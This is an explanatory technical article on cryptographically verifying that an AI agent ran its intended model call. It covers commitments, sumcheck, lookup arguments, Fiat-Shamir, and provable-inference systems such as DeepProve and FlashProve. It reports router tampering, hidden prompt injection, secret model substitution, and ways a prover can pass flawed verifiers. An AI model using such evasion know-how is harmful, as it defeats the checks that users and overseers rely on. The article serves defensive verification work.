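# Verifying that an AI agent ran its intended computation: cryptographic proofs, encrypted computation and tamper-evident logs

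## What there is to verify when an AI agent acts

Verifiable computation is a field of cryptography for checking work done on somebody else's computer. A prover does the computation and supplies evidence about it, and a verifier checks the evidence, preferably with much less effort than repeating the work. AI agents have given the field a new use. An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the program lists the tools the model may use, executes the tool calls in the model's output and feeds the results back. An agent can spend money or change files, usually on machines that the affected person cannot inspect. An agent run is one task carried out by an agent, from the instruction to the last message.

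### A refund in eight events

For example, an online shop might let its agent refund orders of up to 50 dollars. A customer asks for a refund on a 42-dollar order, and the run goes as follows.

1. Instruction: the shop's software starts the agent with the customer's request and the 50-dollar rule.
2. Model call: the agent program sends the model the instruction, a list of tools and a system prompt, which is standing text that the customer never sees. The model's output is a request to look up the order.
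3. Order lookup: the program queries the shop's order database.
4. Lookup result: the database returns a price of 42 dollars.
5. Model call: the program sends the model everything so far, including the lookup result. The output is a request to refund 42 dollars.
6. Refund call: the program passes this request to a payment company.
7. Payment result: the payment company reports that it has returned the money.
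8. Final message: the program fills in a standard text and sends it to the customer.

The customer sees her own request, the final message and, some days later, her bank statement. If the message had been a refusal, she would not know whether the shop had set a lower limit, the model had misread the price or someone had altered a message on the way.

The shop sees its database, the text it sent to the model and the text that came back. But the model normally runs on a provider's machines, and the shop reaches it through an application programming interface (API). Many customers also go through a router or relay, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. The router decrypts each request to forward it, so it can read and change the contents, and users usually cannot inspect what it sends on (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). The shop therefore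 cannot see which model ran or exactly what text went into it.

An auditor who comes in afterwards works from the files the shop gives her. She can check that 42 is less than 50, but not whether the shop deleted an earlier attempt or wrote the lookup result only after the money had gone out. Like the shop, she can't see inside the provider's machines.

### The separate claims

"The agent ran the intended computation" bundles together several claims that need different evidence. A formula for a single model call helps to pull them apart:

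y = F(W, x, r)

Here W is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The input x is all the text the model receives, r is the randomness used in choosing words, and y is the output. F is the procedure that computes y from W, x and r, including its numerical precision and settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar notation, F(·; r), for a randomized function that ideally becomes repeatable once r is fixed.

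The claim that the right model ran is about W and partly about F. A provider might load a smaller model, or a quantized copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision to save memory. The parties therefore have to agree on a specification of "the right model" before they can check the claim. The specification in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) includes the architecture, weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed.

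Checking the inputs means checking x. In the refund run, a hidden line telling the model to refuse whenever possible could change the outcome without changing W. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to routers and to the official APIs, and five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the APIs did (a token is a word or a piece of one). They could not determine whether the routers had added text or altered the token counts. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden prompts inserted by a provider can also distort the output so much that text-based tests wrongly indicate that an honest provider has switched models.

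Sampling needs a closer look. For each position in its output, a model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens, and near zero almost all of it goes to the token with the highest score. Rinberg and colleagues describe a common sampling method in which a seed yields a number u between 0 and 1 for each position. The software adds up the probabilities in a fixed order and takes the first token at which the running total exceeds u. Suppose, in the second model call of the refund run, the token that opens a refund request comes first in that order with probability 0.9, and the token that opens a refusal follows with 0.1. If u is 0.4 the shop pays, and if u is 0.95 it refuses. Both are correct outputs of the right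 model on the right input, so evidence about W and x alone doesn't stop whoever picks u from choosing the result. Sampling can also go wrong by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at the AI developer Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went undetected for weeks and caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in replies to English prompts.

Whether the tool results are genuine has to be verified separately, because the formula takes x as given. If the database returned 42 dollars for an order that cost 420, the second model call could be computed correctly and the refund could still be improper. The formula also covers only one call at a time, so it doesn't establish whether the record of the run contains every event in the order they happened.

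A run may pass all these checks and still not do what anybody wanted. For example, the 50-dollar rule does not specify whether a customer with three 42-dollar orders may have three refunds, and checking the arithmetic cannot settle that question.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and nonces

Methods for checking these claims use a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, designed so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint. If somebody changes "50 dollars" to "500 dollars" in the instruction, its hash no longer matches the original. Logs often arrange hashes in a Merkle tree, so that one value represents a long list of entries.

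A commitment is a short value that fixes data so that its owner cannot change it later. If a provider publishes a commitment to the weights W in January, an auditor can test a June reply against the same weights. A plain hash works as a commitment, but it is bad at hiding data that has few possible values. If the shop publishes the hash of its refund limit, and the limit is a whole number of dollars below 1,000, anyone can find the limit by hashing every candidate. A hiding commitment mixes in a long random value, so it reveals nothing about the data until the owner opens it.

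Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The payment company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the payment result, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the result came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since. A result with a valid signature can still be false.

An old signature also stays valid, so somebody could present last Tuesday's signed payment result as evidence for today's refund. The verifier prevents this replay by sending a nonce, a fresh random value, with each request and accepting only evidence that includes it.

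The prover can vary with what is being proved. The provider is the prover for a model call, the payment company for the payment result, and the shop for the record as a whole.

### Why an honest re-run can give different words

Repeating a model call and comparing the outputs often fails to confirm honest work. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the company Thinking Machines, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In the first sum, rounding removes the 0.1 before the large numbers cancel.

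A model computes its scores through very long sums of this kind. Graphics processors (GPUs) break the sums into blocks, which the software chooses based on the type of chip and the shape of the data. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that nothing makes two chip designs use the same order. Providers also process many customers' requests together, and the batch size affects the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digits can then reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, even at temperature zero, and all later text builds on the token ranked first.

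Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), considers varying server load, and hence varying batch size, the primary cause of this variation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one input through the model Qwen-3-235B, always taking the top-scoring token, gave 80 different outputs. They add that special routines can remove much of the variation when the model, software and chip all stay the same, which is often impossible in real deployments. An auditor who repeats a model call from the refund run and gets different wording therefore learns little. She can tolerate small numerical differences, at the risk of also tolerating small departures from the specification, or she can require arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine, such as whole-number arithmetic.

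### Integrity, confidentiality and completeness

Integrity means nobody has altered the data or the computation, confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the data, and completeness means nothing is missing from the record. A run can have one of these properties and lack the others.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness in many agents to a design that lets a router change traffic that the user only gave it permission to read. Encrypting the connections does not help, because the router is an authorized endpoint of each one. The paper proposes that the model provider sign the parts of a response that the agent will execute, so that the agent's machine can check them before acting.

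Confidentiality can fail even when every answer is correct. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes a campaign in which HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and the routing service OpenRouter disconnected three providers. Fully homomorphic encryption addresses this kind of exposure by letting a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it does not by itself show which computation the server performed.

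Missing entries are hard to detect because every remaining entry may be genuine. Suppose the agent refunded the 42 dollars twice and the shop deleted one refund call and its payment result. The eight remaining events would look like a correct run, even though the customer received 84 dollars. A tamper-evident log lets readers detect if entries were later changed or removed, but it can't prevent this or reveal an event that was never recorded.

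### Why people want the evidence

Serving a large model is expensive, so a provider can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that compares answers with the characteristic patterns of the advertised model. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

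Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They flagged differences from the official answers at seven of the ten cheaper services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. These differences can raise a suspicion of substitution but don't prove it, and outside testing has trouble settling the question. Changed instructions, settings or cached answers can have the same effect, and when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 router-model pairings gained or lost a flag. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that a provider may also substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which can't be detected from any single response.

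Tampering with outputs matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent acts on what it receives. An altered amount in the refund call would move real money. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that in coding work, a router that modifies a response can affect the software as well as the text a developer reads. Luo and colleagues cite a survey of 428 routers in which nine inserted code into responses and 17 accessed credentials that the researchers had planted. Wu and colleagues, however, confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests. Four routers did return tool calls that the request had expressly disabled, but none did so when the test was repeated.

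Evaluators and regulators also worry that the model now in use may differ from the one that was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, divide any safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration passed the test, and that later users reach that same configuration. A model's name does not guarantee the second, because providers change the weights, system prompts, filters and settings behind it, mostly for innocent reasons. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days, without changing the model's name at either point. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its responses, across six model names, and found none of the endpoints stable enough to serve as a reference. They regard a stable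 identity as necessary for a safety claim but not sufficient, since the evaluation itself may be wrong.

The same concern came up in May 2026 at a workshop of more than 100 researchers and engineers. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out proof of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. In November, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that proves a reply came from a committed model. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) cites model substitution by routers and tampering by attackers as reasons for the work. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) adds that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

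Two other mechanisms are alternatives to such proofs. In attestation, a hardware-protected key signs a statement identifying the software loaded in a protected environment. A verifier can also re-run a call and compare activation fingerprints, which are compact summaries of the model's internal values, though Karvonen and colleagues caution that these do not check the sampling. Each mechanism can verify only some of the claims about a run like the refund.

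| Claim | Mechanisms that address it | Condition or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The right model ran | Cryptographic proof; attestation; re-running with activation fingerprints | The verifier needs a copy of the right weights or a trusted commitment to them |
| The inputs were right, hidden prompts included | Cryptographic proof; attestation; re-running; signed requests | The evidence must cover the whole input, and the verifier must know what belongs in it |
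| Sampling followed the agreed procedure | Cryptographic proof; attestation; re-running with a shared seed | A proof must include the sampling step and fix the source of randomness |
| Tool results are genuine | Signature by the tool's operator, with a nonce; attestation of the tool's software | A signature establishes origin and not truth |
| The record is complete and in order | Tamper-evident log | Events that nobody logged leave no trace |
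| Outsiders cannot read the data | Fully homomorphic encryption; protected hardware | Secrecy alone does not show which computation ran |
| The computation matches what people wanted | None of these alone | Somebody has to judge the instruction and the outcome |

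## How a cryptographic proof of a computation works

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A random check of a single matrix product uses many of the ideas behind a cryptographic proof of a whole model call.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Take the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. Each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding the results. The bottom right entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

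Suppose a prover supplies this product. The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 2), and multiplies the product by them:

(AB)r = (19 × 3 + 22 × 2, 43 × 3 + 50 × 2) = (101, 229)

She then starts again from the original matrices, multiplying B by r and A by the result:

Br = (5 × 3 + 6 × 2, 7 × 3 + 8 × 2) = (27, 37)

A(Br) = (1 × 27 + 2 × 37, 3 × 27 + 4 × 37) = (101, 229)

The results agree. If the prover had given 51 instead of 50, the second entry of the first result would have been 231, and the check would have failed.

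Freivalds published this method in 1977. The verifier multiplies matrices by lists of numbers instead of multiplying two matrices together. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes 75 million multiplications of single numbers, compared with 125 billion for ordinary matrix multiplication.

The check can miss an error. For example, [[19, 22], [45, 47]] has two wrong entries, but 45 × 3 + 47 × 2 is also 229, because the errors of +2 and −3 cancel when multiplied by 3 and 2. If the errors in a row are e₁ and e₂, the check misses them only when e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ = 0. If e₁ is not zero, at most one value of r₁ satisfies this equation for any given r₂, and the same is true of r₂ if e₂ is not zero. A verifier who draws each random number from two billion possible values therefore misses the error with a probability of at most one in two billion.

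However, a prover who knew that r would be (3, 2) could choose errors that cancel. The verifier must therefore pick r after the prover has committed to an answer, and the same order matters in every step of a larger proof.

Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, which also gives the verifier a finite set of numbers to draw from. The simplest finite field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. After each operation, the system keeps only the remainder from dividing by p, so 22 becomes 5 if p is 17. This arithmetic is exact, so it avoids the rounding differences that make honest re-runs of a model produce different outputs.

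### From one product to a model call

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have both matrices and their product. In a model call, these are the provider's weights and a huge number of intermediate values, which the provider may want to keep secret and which would be impractical to send. A model also performs operations other than multiplication and addition. A modern proof handles these problems in five steps. FlashProve, from Anthropic, and Sable, which Solberg describes in *Sable* (2026), both follow this outline but use different components.

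| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Write equations | The integer model, which uses only exact whole-number arithmetic | Equations over a finite field that correct intermediate values satisfy |
| Commit | The weights and all intermediate values | A short commitment that fixes them |
| Sumcheck | The equations, the commitment and random numbers from the verifier | Claims about a few values at a random point, which the prover confirms by opening the commitment |
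| Lookups | The inputs and outputs of operations such as rounding, with public tables | Further sums for the sumcheck protocol |
| Fiat-Shamir transform | The exchange of messages between prover and verifier | One file that anyone can check later |

### Writing the computation as equations

A multiplication of a and b with the result c becomes the equation ab − c = 0. Comparisons take more work. In the refund run, the price of 42 dollars must not exceed 50, so the difference 50 − 42 = 8 must not be negative. The prover can show this by writing the difference with six binary digits:

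50 − price = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅

Another equation for each digit, bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0, forces the digit to be 0 or 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 63. If the price were 420 dollars, the difference of −370 would be p − 370 in the field. For a large p, that number does not fit in six binary digits, so the prover could not satisfy the equations.

A finite field keeps only remainders after division by a prime p, so an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary whole numbers. With p = 17, for example, 22 and 5 are treated as equal. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Solberg calculates that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, or about 537 million, which is below this prime. Larger sums may exceed it, so Sable attaches bounds to each operation that keep both sides of its equations below the prime.

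### Committing to the intermediate values

Next, the provider runs the integer model, records every intermediate value and commits to the list. Proof systems use a commitment that lets the provider reveal one random combination of the values and show that it matches the list. An ordinary hash would also fix the list, but the verifier would need all of it to check anything.

This combination comes from a polynomial, an expression that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The four entries of the matrix product, for example, can be numbered with two binary digits, s for the row and t for the column:

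f(s, t) = 19(1 − s)(1 − t) + 22(1 − s)t + 43s(1 − t) + 50st

Setting s and t to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries, but f also has values elsewhere, such as f(2, 3) = 100. If somebody changes the 50 to 51, f(2, 3) becomes 106. The old and new polynomials differ by st, so they agree only where s or t is zero. Changing one entry therefore changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so its value at a random point serves as a fingerprint of the whole list.

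The polynomial f is a multilinear extension, so no variable in it has a power above one. A list of 2ⁿ numbers needs n variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the highest sum of powers in any term, which is 2 for f. Two different polynomials of total degree D agree on at most a fraction D/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives this bound as the reason for choosing multilinear polynomials, since a lower degree makes a random point more likely to expose an error.

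To build the commitment, Sable's prover encodes the values with a Reed-Solomon code. This adds redundant numbers, so two different lists differ in many places after encoding. The prover then arranges the encoded numbers in a Merkle tree and sends a few of its top hashes. Later, the verifier checks random positions in the encoded list to test whether the opened value is consistent with that list.

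### Reducing many equations to one random check

A large model call can produce a trillion equations. The verifier chooses random weights for them after the prover has committed, and the prover has to show that the weighted sum of their left-hand sides is zero. Without the weights, an error of 5 in one equation could cancel an error of −5 in another. In Sable, n random numbers determine the weights for 2ⁿ equations. If any equation is false, the probability that the weighted sum is still zero is at most n/|F|.

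The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check this sum without adding up its terms. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives a small example with the polynomial

g(X₁, X₂, X₃) = 2X₁³ + X₁X₃ + X₂X₃

There are eight ways of setting the three variables to 0 or 1, and the eight values of g add up to 12. The prover claims this total, and the protocol checks the claim one variable at a time.

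1. The prover adds up the terms over X₂ and X₃ but leaves X₁ open, and sends the result, s₁(X₁) = 8X₁³ + 2X₁ + 1. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 11 = 12. She then picks a random number, here 2, and computes s₁(2) = 69.
2. The prover sets X₁ to 2, leaves X₂ open and sends s₂(X₂) = 34 + X₂. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69, picks 3 and computes s₂(3) = 37.
3. The prover sets X₂ to 3 and sends s₃(X₃) = 16 + 5X₃. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37, picks 6 and computes s₃(6) = 46.
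4. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 directly and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. It needs a first polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, for example 8X₁³ + 3X₁ + 1. At X₁ = 2 this gives 71, while the true polynomial gives 69. The prover must then defend a false claim about a smaller sum, and the same happens in the next round. In the last step the verifier computes the true value and finds that it doesn't match the prover's claim.

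The prover escapes only if the false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the verifier's random point. Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, so the chance is at most d/|F| in each round. For n variables, the soundness error is therefore at most

nd/|F|

With n = 40, d = 3 and a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, this comes to 120/2¹²⁴, which is about 2⁻¹¹⁷, or roughly one chance in 10³⁵. The sum has about 1.1 trillion terms, but the prover sends only 160 field elements over the 40 rounds. Sable gets a field of this size by making each random challenge from four numbers below its prime, while the intermediate values remain single numbers.

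In a real proof, the verifier usually cannot compute the last value herself because it depends on intermediate values she has never seen. Instead, the prover opens the commitment at the random point, and the verifier checks the opening.

### Layers and fast matrix products

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed sumcheck around 1990. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, had introduced interactive proofs a few years earlier. For a long time this work was only of theoretical interest. Thaler writes that a naive implementation would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations.

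In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum presented a protocol, now known as GKR, for computations arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output. A sumcheck turns that claim into one about the previous layer, and this repeats until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check without seeing the layers in between. However, GKR requires the prover to carry out the computation in a prescribed way, one addition or multiplication at a time.

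Thaler found a faster protocol for matrix products in 2013. It can be tried on the example above, where the fingerprint of the product was f(2, 3) = 100. Make polynomials from A and B in the same way. With the row digit of A set to 2, its two columns give 5 and 6. With the column digit of B set to 3, its two rows give 8 and 10. Then

5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

So the fingerprint of the product is a sum over fingerprints of A and B, and sumcheck can verify it without the prover sending the product. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 12 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. The prover can compute the product by any method. Its extra work grows with n² for n × n matrices, while the work of ordinary multiplication grows with n³. According to Thaler, the proof slows the prover by a fraction of a percent, whereas GKR would make it many times slower. This comparison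 covers only the matrix product, not the commitments or the other operations in a model.

### Softmax and rounding with lookup tables

Some of these other operations are awkward to write as polynomials. Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, contains an exponential, and models also use it internally to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Rounding is another awkward operation, and models that compute with whole numbers have to round constantly to keep their numbers small.

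The usual solution is a public table of permitted input-output pairs. The prover must show that every pair it used is in the table. Sable has such a table for the exponential, with values scaled so that 1 becomes 1,024 and rounded to whole numbers.

A proof can check rounding with a table of permitted remainders. For example, to divide 229 by 4 and round down, the prover supplies the quotient 57 and the remainder 1. One equation checks that 229 = 4 × 57 + 1, and a lookup in the table checks that the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

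A lookup argument proves many lookups at once. In LogUp, which Haböck published in 2022, each lookup becomes a fraction. If three divisions leave the remainders 1, 3 and 1, then

1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 1) = 2/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3)

The left side has one fraction per lookup. The right side has one fraction per table entry, whose numerator is the number of times the prover used that entry. A forbidden remainder of 29 would add 1/(Z − 29) to the left, and no choice of counts on the right could balance it for every Z. The prover commits to the lookups and counts, the verifier picks a random Z, and a GKR proof shows that the two sums are equal. If the table holds pairs of inputs and outputs, the protocol first uses random multipliers to combine each pair into a single number.

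This works only with fewer than p lookups, because p copies of the forbidden fraction would add up to zero in a field where p counts as zero. Solberg estimates that processing 16,384 tokens with the model Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than Sable's prime of 2.1 billion, so Sable splits the lookups into smaller groups and counts each group separately.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses different methods for the matrix products and the non-linear operations of a language model. It reduces the computation needed to prove the non-linear operations by merging some of their constraints.

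### Removing the interaction

So far the verifier has had to be online to send random numbers. This is inconvenient for an auditor who comes in months later. A transcript would not convince her, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

The Fiat-Shamir transform, from 1986, replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. After each message, the prover hashes the statement and all messages so far and uses the result as the next challenge. The finished proof is a single file, which the verifier checks by recomputing the hashes and running the same tests as before.

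In the matrix example, the prover would hash A, B and the claimed product to obtain r. It might want to add errors of +2 and −3 to the product, which cancel when r is (3, 2), but adding them changes the hash and therefore r. The hash must therefore cover everything the challenge is supposed to depend on, because if a program leaves a message out of the hash, the prover can choose that message after seeing the challenge.

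A prover can still try many false proofs in private until one passes, whereas a live verifier would notice the failed attempts. This is one reason for such small soundness errors. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round for Sable as a whole. The prover's chance of success grows at most in proportion to the number of hashes it computes, so 2⁶⁰ hashes would give a chance of at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

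### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. In sumcheck, the honest prover always succeeds, without any cryptographic assumption. The computation must still stay within the limits of the integer model. In Sable, if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, the output is undefined and the honest prover stops.

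Soundness means that a false statement passes verification with at most a very small probability, called the soundness error. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving statements about the training of language models, soundness prevents a prover from substituting other weights for the committed ones, changing the declared architecture or claiming a result that the committed weights do not achieve.

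Soundness depends on more assumptions with each step. Interactive sumcheck is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the prover cannot predict the verifier's random numbers. Hash-based commitments add the assumption that nobody can find two lists with the same hash. The Fiat-Shamir transform adds another, because the usual security proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are completely random. Cryptographers call a protocol a "proof" only if it is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. They call the others "arguments", which is what the A in zkSNARK stands for.

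The K in zkSNARK stands for "knowledge". An argument of knowledge establishes that the prover has weights that match the commitment and produce the output, not just that such weights exist. We would learn little about the provider's model from a proof that they exist, because a commitment is much shorter than the weights, so many different sets of weights could in principle have the same commitment.

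Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge. In the example above, the verifier learns from the first message that the terms with X₁ = 0 add up to 1, and in a model call such partial sums would contain information about the weights. ZKProof (2020), a standards initiative, explains that combining sumcheck with cryptographic commitments can make the proof both short and zero-knowledge. For zero knowledge, the prover has to use hiding commitments and mask its messages with random values, so the property depends on the commitments being secure and on the prover keeping those values secret. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, but FlashProve's are. Even FlashProve hides the data only from the verifier, since the prover needs it for the computation.

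### How a sound design can still fail

A proof shows that the committed values satisfy the equations. If the equations do not describe the computation correctly, the proof can be valid even when the result is wrong.

Suppose a programmer forgets the lookup that checks the remainder when 229 is divided by 4. The prover could then give a quotient of 50 and a remainder of 29, because 229 = 4 × 50 + 29 is true. Sumcheck and the commitment still work correctly, and the soundness theorem still holds for the equations as written. Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake, because honest proofs still pass.

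Developers therefore also have to test the verifier on false proofs. Solberg altered every message of a Sable proof in turn and checked that the verifier rejected each altered version. He also tried proofs with different weights and with tokens that did not follow from the random seed. In another test, the verifier rejected a proof with a forged normalization step, but accepted it after he removed a single bound from the prover and verifier programs.

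The verifier's program can also omit a necessary check. For example, the sumcheck bound depends on each polynomial having a low degree. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that the soundness proof requires the verifier to check the degree, because a polynomial of higher degree could agree with the true one at many more points.

The Fiat-Shamir transform has a different kind of weakness, which is that a real hash function is a fixed public program and not a random oracle. Cryptographers have long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function, though until recently these were artificial protocols designed to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found the problem in a standard argument based on GKR, which developers had also used in practice. For any hash function, they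 could construct a computation for which the verifier would accept a proof of a false statement. They could also rewrite any computation into an equivalent one with this defect. Any security guarantee would therefore have to take into account how the computation is written, as well as what it computes.

Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations in which this happens "still highly contrived", but agrees that the result rules out a general proof of security for the transform. The computations that break this ordinary protocol are specially constructed. It therefore matters who writes the equations for model proofs, because a provider who could choose them freely would have more room to cheat than one who had to use equations generated from a public specification. However, a public specification does not by itself prove that the hash function is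 safe.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) extended the result to systems that generate their equations from a program. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable if an attacker controls the program. Fenzi's remedy is to derive the first challenge from a hash of the generated equations instead of a hash of the program. He proves that this makes the system as sound as the same protocol applied directly to the equations, though any weakness in that protocol remains.

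Another response to design errors is to have a computer check the mathematics. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* does this for the completeness and soundness of sumcheck. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on a sumcheck theorem imported from a library of such proofs. Solberg reports that FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in the proof-checking language Lean. They tested the C++ and CUDA programs that implement the protocol but did not formally verify them, so a programming error could still make the software deviate from the protocol.

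## Complete proofs of language-model inference and their cost

A complete proof covers a whole model call, including every layer at every token. Until recently, researchers could produce such proofs only for small models or with a great deal of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to Solberg, its largest proof covered a single forward pass of LLaMa-2-13B over 2,048 tokens and took 803 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Committing to the weights, which is done once per model, took another 986 seconds. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT (2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core CPU, nearly 185 times faster than an earlier system called ZKML.

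A forward pass produces the scores for the next token, but a reply has many tokens, each depending on all the earlier ones. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and presents its own system as the first to cover every token of a reply. Writing the generation loop directly as equations would require either a number of equations that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally intensive simulation of computer memory. DeepProve avoids both by proving that the finished output is correct. Because a token's scores depend only on the text before it, the model can process the prompt and the finished reply together in one pass, and the proof confirms that each token follows from the scores at the previous position.

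DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. At the lower rate, a 500-token reply takes almost six minutes to prove. Spreading the proving over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

Other groups divided the proof into smaller parts. *NANOZK* makes a separate proof for each layer, so several machines can work on different layers at the same time. For a model the size of GPT-2, it reports a proving time of 43 seconds, a proof size of 6.9 kilobytes and a verification time of 23 milliseconds. An auditor can save effort by checking only the layers that most affect the output, but full soundness still requires checking every layer, as Wang (2026) cautions in *NanoZK*, a longer version of the paper. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built proofs for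 reusable operations that developers can combine for different model designs.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare published FlashProve. Constantin quotes the company as calling it "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

FlashProve's test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so a token uses about 17 billion parameters. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the prover's work grows with this smaller number. The weights stay in main memory and pass through the GPU in pieces, so a single H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, is enough. The computer also needs 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of main memory.

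The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. This commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, and each client downloads 6.5 MB of it once. The prover then processes finished requests in batches, with at most 1,024 tokens per request. In batches of 24 it processes about 111 tokens per second, so a batch takes almost four minutes. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second and takes about a minute. Constantin reports 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens for the one previous proof of Maverick.

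Each request gets its own 18.78 MB proof. A client can check it in 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU or the weights. The proof keeps the weights secret, which matters to companies with closed models.

The figure of 111 tokens per second counts all the tokens that the model processes. Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one output token per request, the top-scoring token that follows the text in the window. A batch of 24 requests therefore confirms 24 output tokens in about 223 seconds, or roughly one every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it also accepts some tokens that don't have the top score. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still verifies.

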